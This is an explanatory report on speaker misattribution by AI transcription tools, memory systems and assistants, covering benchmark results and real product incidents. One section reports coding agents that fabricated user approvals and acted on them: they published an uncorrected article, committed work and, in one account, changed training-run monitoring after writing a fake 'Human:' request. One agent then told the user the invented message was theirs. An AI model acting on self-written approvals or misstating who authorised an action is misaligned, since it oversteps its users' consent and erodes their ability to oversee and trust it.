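Results for newer models are mixed on accents. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two models transcribed synthetic speech in six accents about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), two commercial speech models answered about 94% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent, and 88% to 90% when it had a Mandarin accent. These studies measured recognition and comprehension, so they don't show whether software is more likely to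 credit words to the wrong person when the speaker has an accent.

#### The same people in the next meeting

An assistant that keeps notes over several weeks has to recognize people when they return. Vispute and colleagues tested this on 129 NOTSOFAR meetings with 12 speakers in total, and on dinner-party recordings. When they calculated cpWER, they matched labels to people once for all the meetings, so software that called Tom "Speaker 3" on Monday and "Speaker 8" on Thursday had a higher error rate.

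One system combined transcription from five commercial providers, including OpenAI and Deepgram, with a shared service for voice profiles. When a voice matched no stored profile, the service created a new one from up to 30 seconds of that speaker's audio. If the service wrongly creates a second profile for Tom, a later search for Tom's commitments will miss some of them. If it matches Dana's voice to Tom's profile, it attributes Dana's commitments to Tom. The first profile matters most because the service compares later recordings with it.

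Four of the five providers assigned each word or segment to a single speaker and didn't mark where voices overlapped, so the researchers couldn't remove mixed speech before creating a voice profile. Tom's profile could then contain some of Dana's voice, and that error would carry over into later meetings.

The best system had an average error rate of 47.1%, and the next best 54.8%, across clean office recordings, the same recordings with added noise, and the dinner parties. These figures include misheard words and two difficult sets of recordings, so they don't mean that half of all statements in an ordinary meeting are credited to the wrong person. The best system was the researchers' own product, and they chose the profile service that its competitors had to use.

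### Models that listen to the recording

Some models take audio directly, so they could use the sound of a voice as well as the words. M3-SLU tests whether this helps them answer questions about particular speakers. Its 12,873 items come from four collections: dinner parties, AMI business meetings, two-person conversations and the television series *Friends*. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the items from correct transcripts of excerpts mostly one to three minutes long, and human annotators checked the items.

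In 4,926 of the items, a model has to give a short answer, such as an object or place that a certain speaker mentioned. The other 7,947 are true-or-false questions about whether the same person said or did two things.

| Input | Model | Short answers correct | Same-speaker items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript with speakers | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| Commercial transcript (AssemblyAI) | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 54.5% |
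| Transcript from an open pipeline | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| Transcript from an open pipeline | Mistral 24B | 80.7% | 65.4% |
| Audio | Voxtral 24B | 83.8% | 51.7% |
| Audio | Qwen3-Omni 30B | 77.6% | 57.6% |
| Audio, 100 items only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 54% |
| Audio, 100 items only | GPT-4o Audio | 32% | 51% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that models understand what people say but can't track who says it. The same-speaker scores are weak evidence for this. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored not far above chance even with a perfect transcript and the right name on every line, so transcription errors can't explain its failures. Either the model was too weak for the task or some of the questions were unclear. The larger Mistral model scored higher with a worse transcript, which suggests that Llama was too weak, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test Mistral on the correct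 transcripts.

The short answers are more informative about transcription. The same Llama model's score fell from 95.8% to 78.6% when it received the open pipeline's transcript, which contained wrong words and wrong labels. It is unknown how much of the drop came from the labels, and Kwon and colleagues note that some of the answers can be found from context alone.

Newer models do better. In *MP-Bench*, Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026) played synthetic discussions between three people to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked questions whose answer was one of the speakers' names. It was right 78% of the time. Given a correct transcript with anonymous labels such as "Speaker 1", it was right 94% of the time, because it could work out the names from the way people addressed each other. Without any labels, it was right 27% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing.

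The 27% and the 94% partly reflect the choice of questions, since Shih and colleagues kept only those that a language model got wrong from a transcript without speaker information and right once it had the speakers' names. The 78% is still notable because the conditions were so favourable, with no overlapping speech or background noise and three voices that were easy to tell apart. Two colleagues who sound alike would be a harder test. Ten models built for live conversation did much worse on the same questions, and the best reached 37%.

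### What the errors do to the summary

Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues (2025) report in *Summarizing Speech*, a survey of the field, that recognition errors make summaries less informative and less coherent. In *MEDSAGE* (2024), researchers added artificial recognition errors to the medical dialogues used to train a summarizer, which improved its results on faulty transcripts by up to 16%.

To see how wrong speaker labels affect summaries, Cornell and colleagues damaged correct transcripts of office meetings. In one version they deleted half the words at random, in another they gave each utterance a random speaker, and in a third they did both. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote summaries of about 200 words, with instructions to make clear who had said what. It also summarized the transcripts produced by the competition systems. GPT-4o graded the summaries on criteria that included consistency with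 the correct transcript.

The grades hardly differed between competition systems with error rates of about 11% and about 70%, measured with a version of cpWER that also checks timing. Among the damaged transcripts, Cornell and colleagues report a clear drop in grades only for the two with missing words. The transcripts with random speaker labels had an error rate of 114%. A word under the wrong label counts as at most two errors, so at least 57% of the words must have been mislabeled.

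Cornell and colleagues see the stable grades mainly as a sign that language models recover well from transcription errors. That is plausible for misheard words, but it can't fully explain the results for random speaker labels, since many remarks would fit more than one speaker. The grader more likely gave little weight to names. It did respond to transcription errors, since its consistency grades tended to fall when the competition transcripts got worse. But the researchers didn't count how many statements the summaries credited to the wrong person, so a good grade in this test doesn't show that the names were right.

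In *Counterfactual Analysis for Spoken Dialogue Summarization*, Banerjee and Maeda took three AMI meetings, replaced the speaker with "unknown" in up to 40% of utterances, and had GPT-4 both write and grade the summaries. The grades stayed high throughout, but names became rarer as the number of unknown speakers increased. In one meeting, the summary of the intact transcript named Gabriel and Reissa, while the summary made with unknown speakers in 40% of utterances named nobody.

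Three meetings are too few for a reliable estimate. An "unknown" label is a milder error than a wrong name because the summarizer can see that information is missing. Priya and Tom can ask who will have the fix ready by Friday if the notes leave out the name, but if the notes wrongly name Priya, Tom may assume that the work is no longer his.

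## Do assistants keep people apart across long threads and group chats?

In a long group chat, an assistant has more people and more versions of each decision to mix up, and how well it keeps them apart depends heavily on how the software stores the conversation. In tests published in 2026, software that turned messages into short notes often lost the speaker or the earlier version of a decision, and usually did worse than a simple search through the original messages. Newer systems that keep the originals do much better, though in one test, one of the strongest still correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about changed decisions.

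Most of these tests have the assistant answer questions about a conversation rather than summarize it. They are still relevant, because an assistant that can't identify who made a decision can't credit the right person in a summary.

### What length adds

The example thread covers one decision and about six hours. A real channel can run for months and cover several releases at once. That makes a short message such as "Make it the 21st" hard to place, and a search for "release date" may miss it because it contains neither word. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory*: messages with similar wording can describe incompatible stages of a decision, and the message that settles it may share few words with a later question.

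An assistant can reread the whole conversation each time it answers a question, but that is expensive. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, spent about $260 answering 2,395 questions from full chat histories, and $55 when a search picked out the relevant messages first.

Memory systems instead use a language model to extract facts from messages as they arrive, then store those facts. When someone asks a question, the system fetches the facts that look relevant and passes them to a model, which writes the answer. If that model never receives the original messages, it can't restore a name or a time that the stored fact leaves out.

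### How a stored fact loses its speaker and its date

Suppose the software keeps one entry for the release date and overwrites it whenever a message gives a different date.

| Time | Message | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:07 | Priya proposes the 14th. | Release date: the 14th (09:07) |
| 11:30 | Dana denies agreeing to the 14th and reports hearing the 21st from Tom. | Release date: the 21st (11:30) |
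| 15:10 | Tom writes "Make it the 21st." | Release date: the 21st (11:30) |

The errors in this entry are easy to miss because the final date is correct. The software replaced Priya's proposal with the date in Dana's message, so the entry doesn't show that the two disagreed. It also records the change at 11:30, when Dana was only reporting what Tom had said. Tom's own message gave the same date, so the software left the entry unchanged. An assistant working from this entry would report that the date moved at 11:30 and wouldn't mention any objection.

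A system that links the new record to the old one, as SPEAKERMEM-R1 does, can avoid this. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested four open-source memory frameworks that, as set up for the test, kept only the new preference when somebody's preference changed. The benchmark has 43 invented groups of 4 to 30 members, including families, friends and neighbours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their chats and 1,031 questions about them, and human reviewers checked the questions. Some questions are about who expressed a certain view when two people could plausibly have done so, and others are about how and why someone's preference changed.

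GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, answered all the questions. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| What the model received | Who said it | What changed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Original messages found by a search | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Facts stored by Subject-Mem | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Facts stored by Graphiti | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Facts stored by LangMem | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
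| Facts stored by Mem0 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Facts stored by Cognee | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Since the chats and the answering model were the same in every row, the differences come from what the software stored and retrieved. Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 put everyone's messages into a shared store, where Sarah's remark about Mike can become a fact about Sarah. In the example thread, they might file "Tom told me the 21st" under Dana, and a search for facts about Tom would miss it. Subject-Mem, which Owolabi built for comparison, files each fact under the person it describes. That change alone brought its results close to those from searching the original messages.

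Storage is less likely to explain the low scores for changed preferences, because the model scored only 0.28 even when given the whole conversation. Stronger answering models raised scores overall, but the four frameworks still scored below the other methods. All four ran with shared settings instead of their own defaults, so an application tuned for one of them might lose fewer names.

Owolabi also tried storing disagreement explicitly, in another experimental system called SMG that kept a separate link for each person who dissented from a group decision. SMG scored 0.70 on questions about such decisions, against 0.57 to 0.62 for the four frameworks and 0.66 for the whole conversation. The advantage is modest, but it applies to objections like Dana's.

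### GroupMemBench: questions that depend on who is asking

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated workplace chats. GPT-5 wrote 30,000 messages for each of four domains: technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Each domain has 6 to 18 participants with different jobs and writing styles. A program chose who wrote next and which message they answered, which produced side discussions and exchanges between projects. It also added factual mistakes, disagreements and 352 reversals of earlier decisions.

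Every question comes from a particular participant, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. The answer to "Which date did I want?" would be the 14th if Priya asked and the 21st if Tom did. The researchers compared eight methods, five of them memory systems, and used GPT-5 to write the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for keyword search, Hindsight (which had the highest average), and the best method on each type of question.

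| Question type | What it requires | Keyword search | Hindsight | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Connecting messages from different threads | 40.1 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Knowledge update | Following a decision that changed | 25.2 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Term ambiguity | Understanding a word as the asker's role uses it | 14.2 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| User-implicit | Working out what "I" refers to | 40.8 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
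| Temporal | Working out dates and their order | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Abstention | Recognizing that the chat has no answer | 78.0 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Average | | 43.2 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

The keyword search, a decades-old method called BM25, did better on average than four of the five memory systems. Building its index required no language model, while the memory systems cost up to $51 to process one domain.

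Questions about changed decisions were the hardest. HippoRAG had the best score, 27.1%. Hindsight scored 17.8%, which Yang, Lai and colleagues attribute to the way it combines notes from several messages, because the combined notes can preserve an old decision. Mem0 scored 4.7%, and they report that it stored new statements beside obsolete ones without settling which applied. This is the opposite of overwriting, but it also leaves the answering model unable to tell how the decision developed.

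These percentages come from questions selected for difficulty, so they aren't everyday error rates. The researchers had a baseline system search the chat and try to answer each question. If it succeeded, a language model made the question harder, and only questions that the baseline got wrong entered the benchmark. An assistant that scores 46% here might answer most ordinary questions correctly. The filter is unlikely to have favoured keyword search, since it removed questions that a search-based system could already answer.

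#### Where the names went

One question from the finance chats shows several ways an assistant can lose track of who said what. A compliance officer, User_13, asks who has to agree on the formatting rules for a plan. Several colleagues had discussed the same problem, but User_13 had written that Finance and Data Engineering needed to agree.

Keyword search found this message with its author and time, and GPT-5 answered correctly. Mem0 returned notes on other people's messages, two of them reduced to the same topic label, and GPT-5 guessed that the answer was the Legal, Risk and Reporting teams. A-Mem kept the authors' names but returned three posts by another colleague, so GPT-5 gave no answer.

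HippoRAG found similar requests by other people. GPT-5 merged their lists and added quality assurance and the owners of the report templates to the two correct departments. It thus misattributed colleagues' requests to User_13. Hindsight had also rewritten the original message, but its note still connected User_13 with the request and the two departments, and the answer was correct. Rewriting a message is therefore safe if the note keeps these details together.

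Most errors across the benchmark occurred because the software didn't find the relevant message for GPT-5 to use. Depending on the method, this happened for 41% to 79% of questions, while GPT-5 had the message and still answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. Questions about ambiguous terms were an exception, with accuracy mostly below 40% even when the right message was available.

GPT-4o-mini extracted the facts for the memory systems, so a stronger model might have preserved more names. Owolabi found no overall gain from using the larger GPT-4o for this step in Graphiti, but GPT-4o is old too.

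### Systems that keep the original messages

By September 2026, the best GroupMemBench score had risen well above 46%. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 68.2% for EGMemory, a system that stores every message with its author and time. When a message seems to change an earlier decision, a language model proposes a link between the two. Ordinary code then checks that the new value appears in the message and that the earlier decision is stored. The links form a chain of messages, much like the linked records in SPEAKERMEM-R1.

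These chains explain only part of the improvement. Without access to them, EGMemory still scored 63.2%. Limiting it to one round of searching instead lowered its score to 60.3%, while keyword search with the same answering model scored 45.5%. Much of the gain apparently came from better searching, including the chance to search again after reading the first results.

EGMemory answered 46.7% of the questions about changed decisions correctly, a large improvement but still less than half. When the chat contained no answer, it correctly reported this for 79.1% of questions, compared with 92.8% for Mem0. Lu and colleagues suggest that EGMemory did worse here because it keeps searching for evidence before reporting that there is no answer. In a summary, the same tendency could lead an assistant to name an owner for a task that nobody had accepted.

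Guo and colleagues' system, T-Mem, uses time to find messages that a search would miss. It looks for periods when relevant messages cluster, then reads the original conversation around them for replies and corrections. It also marks whether a message changes an earlier one or only adds to it. In the thread, a search might find Priya's proposal and Dana's denial, and reading the next few hours of messages would lead to "Make it the 21st."

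T-Mem scored 63.1% with GPT-5.5, while the strongest existing method scored 54.5% in the same test. T-Mem's score is harder to compare with EGMemory's 68.2%, because different models wrote and graded the answers. Both systems also rely on correct speaker labels, so they would preserve any wrong name in a meeting transcript.

### When the model reads everything

A model given the entire conversation doesn't depend on stored facts, but it may still fail to connect what one person said in different places. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with EverMemBench, a year of simulated chat from five company projects, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each project has several group chats, about 38 participants and roughly 10,000 messages.

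The researchers first gave models the whole history of a project, then only the messages needed for the answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash, whole history | Gemini 3 Flash, needed messages | GPT-4.1-mini, whole history | GPT-4.1-mini, needed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 97.7 | 98.1 | 83.6 | 99.5 |
| One person's work across groups | 26.5 | 88.4 | 2.4 | 98.0 |
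| The time between two events | 45.0 | 54.3 | 7.0 | 60.0 |

To answer a question about one person's work, such as what the owner of Task A did next, the model has to identify the owner and then follow that person through other discussions. Both models could usually do this once they had the right messages.

Hu, Chen and colleagues see attribution across groups as the main obstacle. But their experiment can't separate attribution from search, because whoever supplies the needed messages has already found them and chosen the right person. In the abstract, they report 26% accuracy even with the needed messages supplied, but in their tables that figure is for the whole history.

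Averaged over all the models and memory systems, accuracy fell from 54.5% for questions about one group to 33.6% for two groups and 19.7% for three. Some of the decline may be due to the type of question, since following a person's work presumably involves more groups than finding a single fact.

Questions about time remained difficult even when the model had the messages it needed. Participants sometimes announced that a task was finished before it was, or mentioned its completion a day later, so the model had several plausible dates to choose from. In one example, seven days passed between the start of a task and its archiving, but a model that picked the wrong starting point would answer 244 days. A model summarizing when a team settled a question must likewise choose among the first proposal, a premature announcement and the final decision.

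EverMemBench's results for changed rules look much better than GroupMemBench's. Gemini 3 Flash chose the current rule every time when it had the whole history. EGMemory correctly answered 97.4% of EverMemBench's questions about updates and 46.7% of GroupMemBench's. EverMemBench is multiple choice, while GroupMemBench uses questions selected for their difficulty, some of which require the earlier decision or the reason for the change. Picking the latest rule from a list is evidently much easier than working out how a group arrived at it.

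Memory systems helped or hurt depending on the model. Hu, Chen and colleagues tested four, and all of them lowered Gemini 3 Flash's overall score, from 72.6% to between 52.1% and 59.3%. Two of the four slightly raised the score of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. When software selects the facts for a strong model, it can leave out useful context.

### Real chats and the step from answering to writing

Hu, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from 80,299 messages in 50 real Chinese group chats in which an assistant took part. They replaced the names and rewrote personal details. In one chat, nine people plan a trip starting on 1 May, and a day later they move the departure to 30 April. An assistant loses points if it uses the old date when someone asks for a reminder about tickets and costs.

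With the full history available, GPT-5.6-terra recalled 68.5% of the required facts when a question depended on one memory, 43.6% when it depended on several, and 37.7% when some of them conflicted. In the paper, the reference answer to a question about conflicting memories includes both the old and the new value, so part of the last drop may come from answers that correctly gave the current value but left out the earlier one.

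In other items, the assistant has to write something, such as a plan, a reminder or a summary for the group. These tasks are closer to what people want from an assistant, and recall scores were a poor guide to performance on them. EverMemOS, the memory system with the best recall, scored 0.621 on recall, against 0.570 for GPT-5.6-terra with the full history, but only 0.247 on the writing tasks, against 0.431.

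One reason is that a direct question usually mentions the relevant fact, while a writing request often doesn't. "Did Dana object to the 14th?" contains words that help a search find Dana's message. "Summarize the release discussion" doesn't mention an objection, so the software may not retrieve her message. Of the facts that the memory systems failed to use in writing, 36% never reached the model, and the model left out the other 64% despite receiving them. An assistant can therefore answer a question about Dana's objection correctly but omit the objection from a summary.

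### Quoted and forwarded email

These four benchmarks use chat messages, each with one author and one time, but an email can contain text by several people from several dates. Suppose the example thread had been by email and Tom's last reply had quoted everything before it. Software that files text under the sender and date in the header could record "Then let's plan the 14th" as Tom's words from 15:10. Both the speaker and the time would be wrong, and the old proposal would look as recent as the date that replaced it.

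Each reply could add another copy. A search might then return the 14th five times and the 21st once, even though Priya proposed the 14th only once. A summarizer that treats repetition as a sign of importance or agreement would give the old date too much weight.

Deleting quoted text prevents the duplicates but can remove context. If Dana answers point by point between quoted lines, "No" means little without the line above it. A forwarded message may also be the recipient's only copy. The software would need to keep the quoted passage and store its original author and date separately from those of the message that quotes or forwards it. High scores on chat benchmarks don't show that an assistant can do this, because the tests don't include nested messages.

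### Whose word counts

An assistant can get every name right and still follow the wrong person. Suppose it manages the release calendar as well as the summary, and Priya proposes the 14th, but Tom has the authority to decide. If the assistant wrote that Tom proposed the 14th, it would be making an attribution error. If it credited Priya but put her date in the calendar, the attribution would be correct, but it would have misjudged who had authority.

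Muses-Bench, the set of tests that included the false consensus on a 10:30 meeting, covers both problems. In one test, Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave 26 models requests from 2 to 10 named users with different levels of authority and asked them to list which requests to accept. The F1 score falls when a model accepts invalid requests or rejects valid ones, and 100 is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9. Llama-3-8B, a small model, scored lowest at 14.8.

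A separate test measured whether models followed the requests they should, for example by keeping a report under a word limit. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when the users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Qwen3.5-397B dropped more, from 92.4% to 82.0%, while GLM-5.3 dropped only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

These declines could mean that a model mixed up the users or that it misjudged their authority. The researchers also gave four older models the requests of the highest-ranking users one at a time, with nobody else present. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8, while GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. Having other people in the conversation therefore accounts for some of the errors, but only in some models.

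Another variation, which isolates authority more clearly, gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and explained in the prompt that titles didn't determine priority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than when titles and authority agreed, while the other three models barely changed. The names were equally clear in both versions, so Claude's decline suggests that it gave job titles too much weight.

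The meeting test offers better evidence about keeping people apart. The same four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organizer supplied everybody's availability, although the participants' constraints stayed the same. Tracking separate speakers was probably a large part of the difficulty, but the organizer also answered straight from the participants' calendars, which left the model with less to negotiate.

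The format of the names in the prompt made little difference, even when users falsely claimed to have permission to see restricted information. Group size made more difference in the meeting test, where models found a suitable time less often and needed more turns to do it as groups grew from 2 to 20 people.

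## What has happened when products in use credited the wrong source?

Products in everyday use have credited words to people and organizations that never wrote them. Coding assistants have acted on approvals that no user gave, iPhones have shown a false headline under the BBC's name, and an AI-drafted police report treated a film playing in the background as part of the incident. In most of these cases, the person who noticed the error already knew what the source had said. Incidents like these are not enough to estimate how often such errors happen.

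The most detailed reports come from people who use coding assistants. In these reports, the assistant wrote something and then treated it as the user's words, so the mix-up was between user and assistant rather than between named colleagues.

### Instructions that the user never gave

In January 2026, software developer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude Code can change files and run commands on a user's computer. As Dwyer recounts in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), Claude found five real mistakes and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos uncorrected. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and republished the article.

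Dwyer had been running coding assistants with their permission checks switched off, so an invented instruction could take effect without anyone confirming it. In a second case, which did no damage, Claude asked whether to retry the routes missing from an unfinished search for cheap flights. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing that the results were good enough and that "I" would look up the missing routes by hand.

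Dwyer followed up in April with *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), which includes reports from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip), then claimed that the user had given that instruction. In another, from a user called nathell, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and treated its own answer as the user's approval.

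In the LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, described a variant in which Claude hadn't asked anything. Young reported that between periodic checks on training runs, Claude Code sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" that asked for a change to the monitoring, and then made the change. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

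Another user replied to Young with an excerpt from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit its work and update a file of standing instructions. When a notice arrived that a background agent had finished, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit", followed by a detailed instruction for the file. The user interrupted and objected that they had never typed that. This time Claude accepted the correction and reported that it had changed nothing.

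Apart from Young's monitoring loop, most of these conversations had reached a point where a person would normally reply. Claude had asked a question or listed some problems, and the invented message was a plausible reply. That makes the error easy to miss in a transcript, and a later summary would repeat it. Suppose an assistant asked Priya whether to book the release for the 14th and then itself wrote "Yes, book it". A summarizer that attributed that answer to Priya would report that she had approved the date.

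### A fault in the software or in the model?

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its commands. Dwyer suspected that it was labelling some of Claude's internal reasoning as the user's words, which would explain why Claude was confident that Dwyer had sent them. After the April article appeared, people reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added an update, leaving the cause open and noting that the problem seems to occur when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in.

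The role "user" in Claude Code's records is a poor guide to who wrote an entry. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code threads and found that 86.7% of the 17,305 entries under that role were not plausibly typed by a person. These were mainly tool results and text that Claude Code had inserted. Saved records may differ from what the model receives, but Anthropic's interface also delivers tool results inside user messages. A model that relied on the role alone would therefore mistake a lot of program output for a person's words.

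But a wrong label can't explain where the words came from. "That's enough, thanks!" sounds like a customer's reply, not like reasoning about flights, so the model had probably started writing the user's side of the conversation. The excerpt posted in reply to Young also favours role confusion in the model. Claude Code displayed the invented approval with the symbol it uses for Claude's messages and the user's protest with the symbol for typed input, so at least the part of the software that draws the screen had the source right. However, the model's input could have been labelled differently from the screen.

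A case from Cursor, a code editor that can run Claude, involved both kinds of fault. A user described it on Cursor's forum in May 2026, in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The agent, running on Opus 4.7, had offered options A, B and C. A message in Chinese then appeared, choosing B, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's words. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded as if they had.

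Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The software sometimes flagged a complete reply as interrupted and prompted the model to continue it. The model also copied the tags for user messages into its own output, where they could be mistaken for a real message. Together, the bugs caused a loop that used up part of the user's paid quota. Staff later wrote that the false interruptions were much less common in newer versions, but that the team was still tracking the fake user messages. The user received about $30 in compensation and stopped using Cursor.

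A model's stray text can also look like a system message. Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, reported on its status page that Opus 4.7 sometimes produced unexpected comments about whether harmless code was "malicious", and that these could make the model stop working on a task. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and later marked it resolved.

A combination of two faults fits most of these reports. The model writes a likely user reply, and the software lets the model continue instead of waiting for a real one. Either fault alone would do less harm, since software that always waited for typed input would give the user a chance to reject the invented reply.

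### Anthropic's changes

In an April 2026 postmortem on complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic described a bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. Users experienced this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic's release notes address invented approvals more directly.

In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that had made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as if the user had typed them. Such messages can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, in which Claude Code asks the user for permission less often. The error was in the software, and the fix doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

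A change in July is closer to what Dwyer and the others saw. When a background task finishes, the notice to the model now includes a statement that no human input has occurred. Anthropic gives the purpose as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on", which matches the excerpt in which Claude approved its own proposal just after such a notice. Anthropic thus acknowledges that invented approvals had been a problem, but doesn't explain in the release note what produced them. The fix also still depends on the model taking the added statement into account.

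*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an outside review of the release notes, describes several related changes between May and July. A message from one Claude Code session to another no longer carries the user's permissions. An agent can assign work to a subordinate agent, but its instructions don't count as human approval. The review counted roughly 90 entries on security and permissions in 58 releases, though it did so by keyword.

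Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* documents another option for developers who build their own assistants. They can add an instruction partway through a conversation under the system role, so that the model doesn't receive it as ordinary user text.

These measures mainly limit what a false approval can lead to. An assistant could still write a false approval and later tell the user, as Claude told Dwyer, "that was your message".

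### False headlines under a publisher's name

Phone notifications raise a different problem because the summary appears under the name of an organization that readers trust. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software combined several BBC News alerts into one, which included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The notification's other items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which made the false one more believable.

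The BBC complained to Apple. A similar summary of New York Times alerts had stated in November that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. Neither case is strictly a misattribution, because nobody had made the statement. But the effect on the publisher is much the same, because readers blame it for a claim it never published.

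Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when its software had written a summary. In January 2025, after more errors, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. They returned later that year as an option in iOS 26, with a warning that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline. Readers can tell from the warning that software wrote the summary, but they still have to open the article to check whether the publisher made the claim.

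In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a much larger check of AI answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three had them in fewer than 25%.

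The sourcing category includes missing sources as well as wrong or misleading ones, so the share of answers that credited a claim to the wrong publisher may be lower than 31%. The journalists tested consumer versions from the spring of 2025, and newer models may do better.

An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found that 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article. In one answer, Perplexity attributed to the BBC a description of Iran as showing "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive", although the BBC's article described neither that way. This goes further than viewpoint distortion, because the assistant gave the publisher an opinion it hadn't expressed. Meeting notes could do the same to Priya by making her report of Legal's position sound like a complaint about it.

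### A court reporter and a police report

Some errors confuse the person who reports an event with the person it is about. In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered criminal trials for decades, typed his name into Microsoft's Copilot. It described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, apparently because his byline was on many articles about them. Microsoft removed the answers after a complaint, but they reappeared within days.

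In the police case, officers in Heber City, Utah, were trying out software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. According to one draft, an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told Fox 13, a local television station, that the software had picked up sound from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. He said the department had learned from the episode how important it was to correct the drafts. The frog error was obvious, but if the film had been a crime drama, the software might have put a plausible threat or confession into the report.

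Comparable cases from office meetings seldom become public, partly because the notes are confidential. Another reason may be that people who read a wrong account of a meeting come to remember it that way. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026), lawyers and privacy advocates worry mainly about where the recordings go.

### How a wrong summary changes what people remember

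In September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno published an experiment on this effect, *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched one of two 25-second animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. The clips were nearly identical, except that one junction had a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

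Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of the clip and answered 12 questions, each with two possible answers. For some of them, the summary named the wrong sign. The results cover 328 people:

| Summary | Identified the sign correctly |
|---|---|
| Matched the clip | 83.6% |
| Named the wrong sign | 44.8% |

People who read the matching summary were right 38.8 percentage points more often than those who read the misleading one. Their odds of being right were about six times as high, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Nearly all participants (96.6%) remembered whether it was day or night in the clip, so they hadn't simply forgotten it.

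SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss, but the difference from 50% is too small to matter. If the two groups were about equal in size, guessing alone could easily produce that score. Some of the misled participants may have adopted the false sign while others still remembered the real one, or many may have become unsure and guessed. Either way, after the wrong summary, their memory of the sign was no use as a check.

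The researchers had deliberately put the wrong sign in the summaries. To see what errors AI systems make on their own, they also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the clips. Each summary contained 7 to 21 errors, and 19 of the 20 left out the collision. Two clips and one prompt are too few to estimate how often such systems make mistakes, and the researchers didn't test whether these errors would change anyone's memory.

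The effect could be weaker or stronger in a meeting than it was with the clip. People in a meeting take part in the conversation and often care about the outcome, so Dana would probably remember refusing the 14th. But an hour of discussion contains far more to remember than 25 seconds of video, and Priya and Tom have less reason than Dana to remember exactly who objected. The experiment tested memory of a road sign, so it can't show how large the effect would be on memory of who said what.

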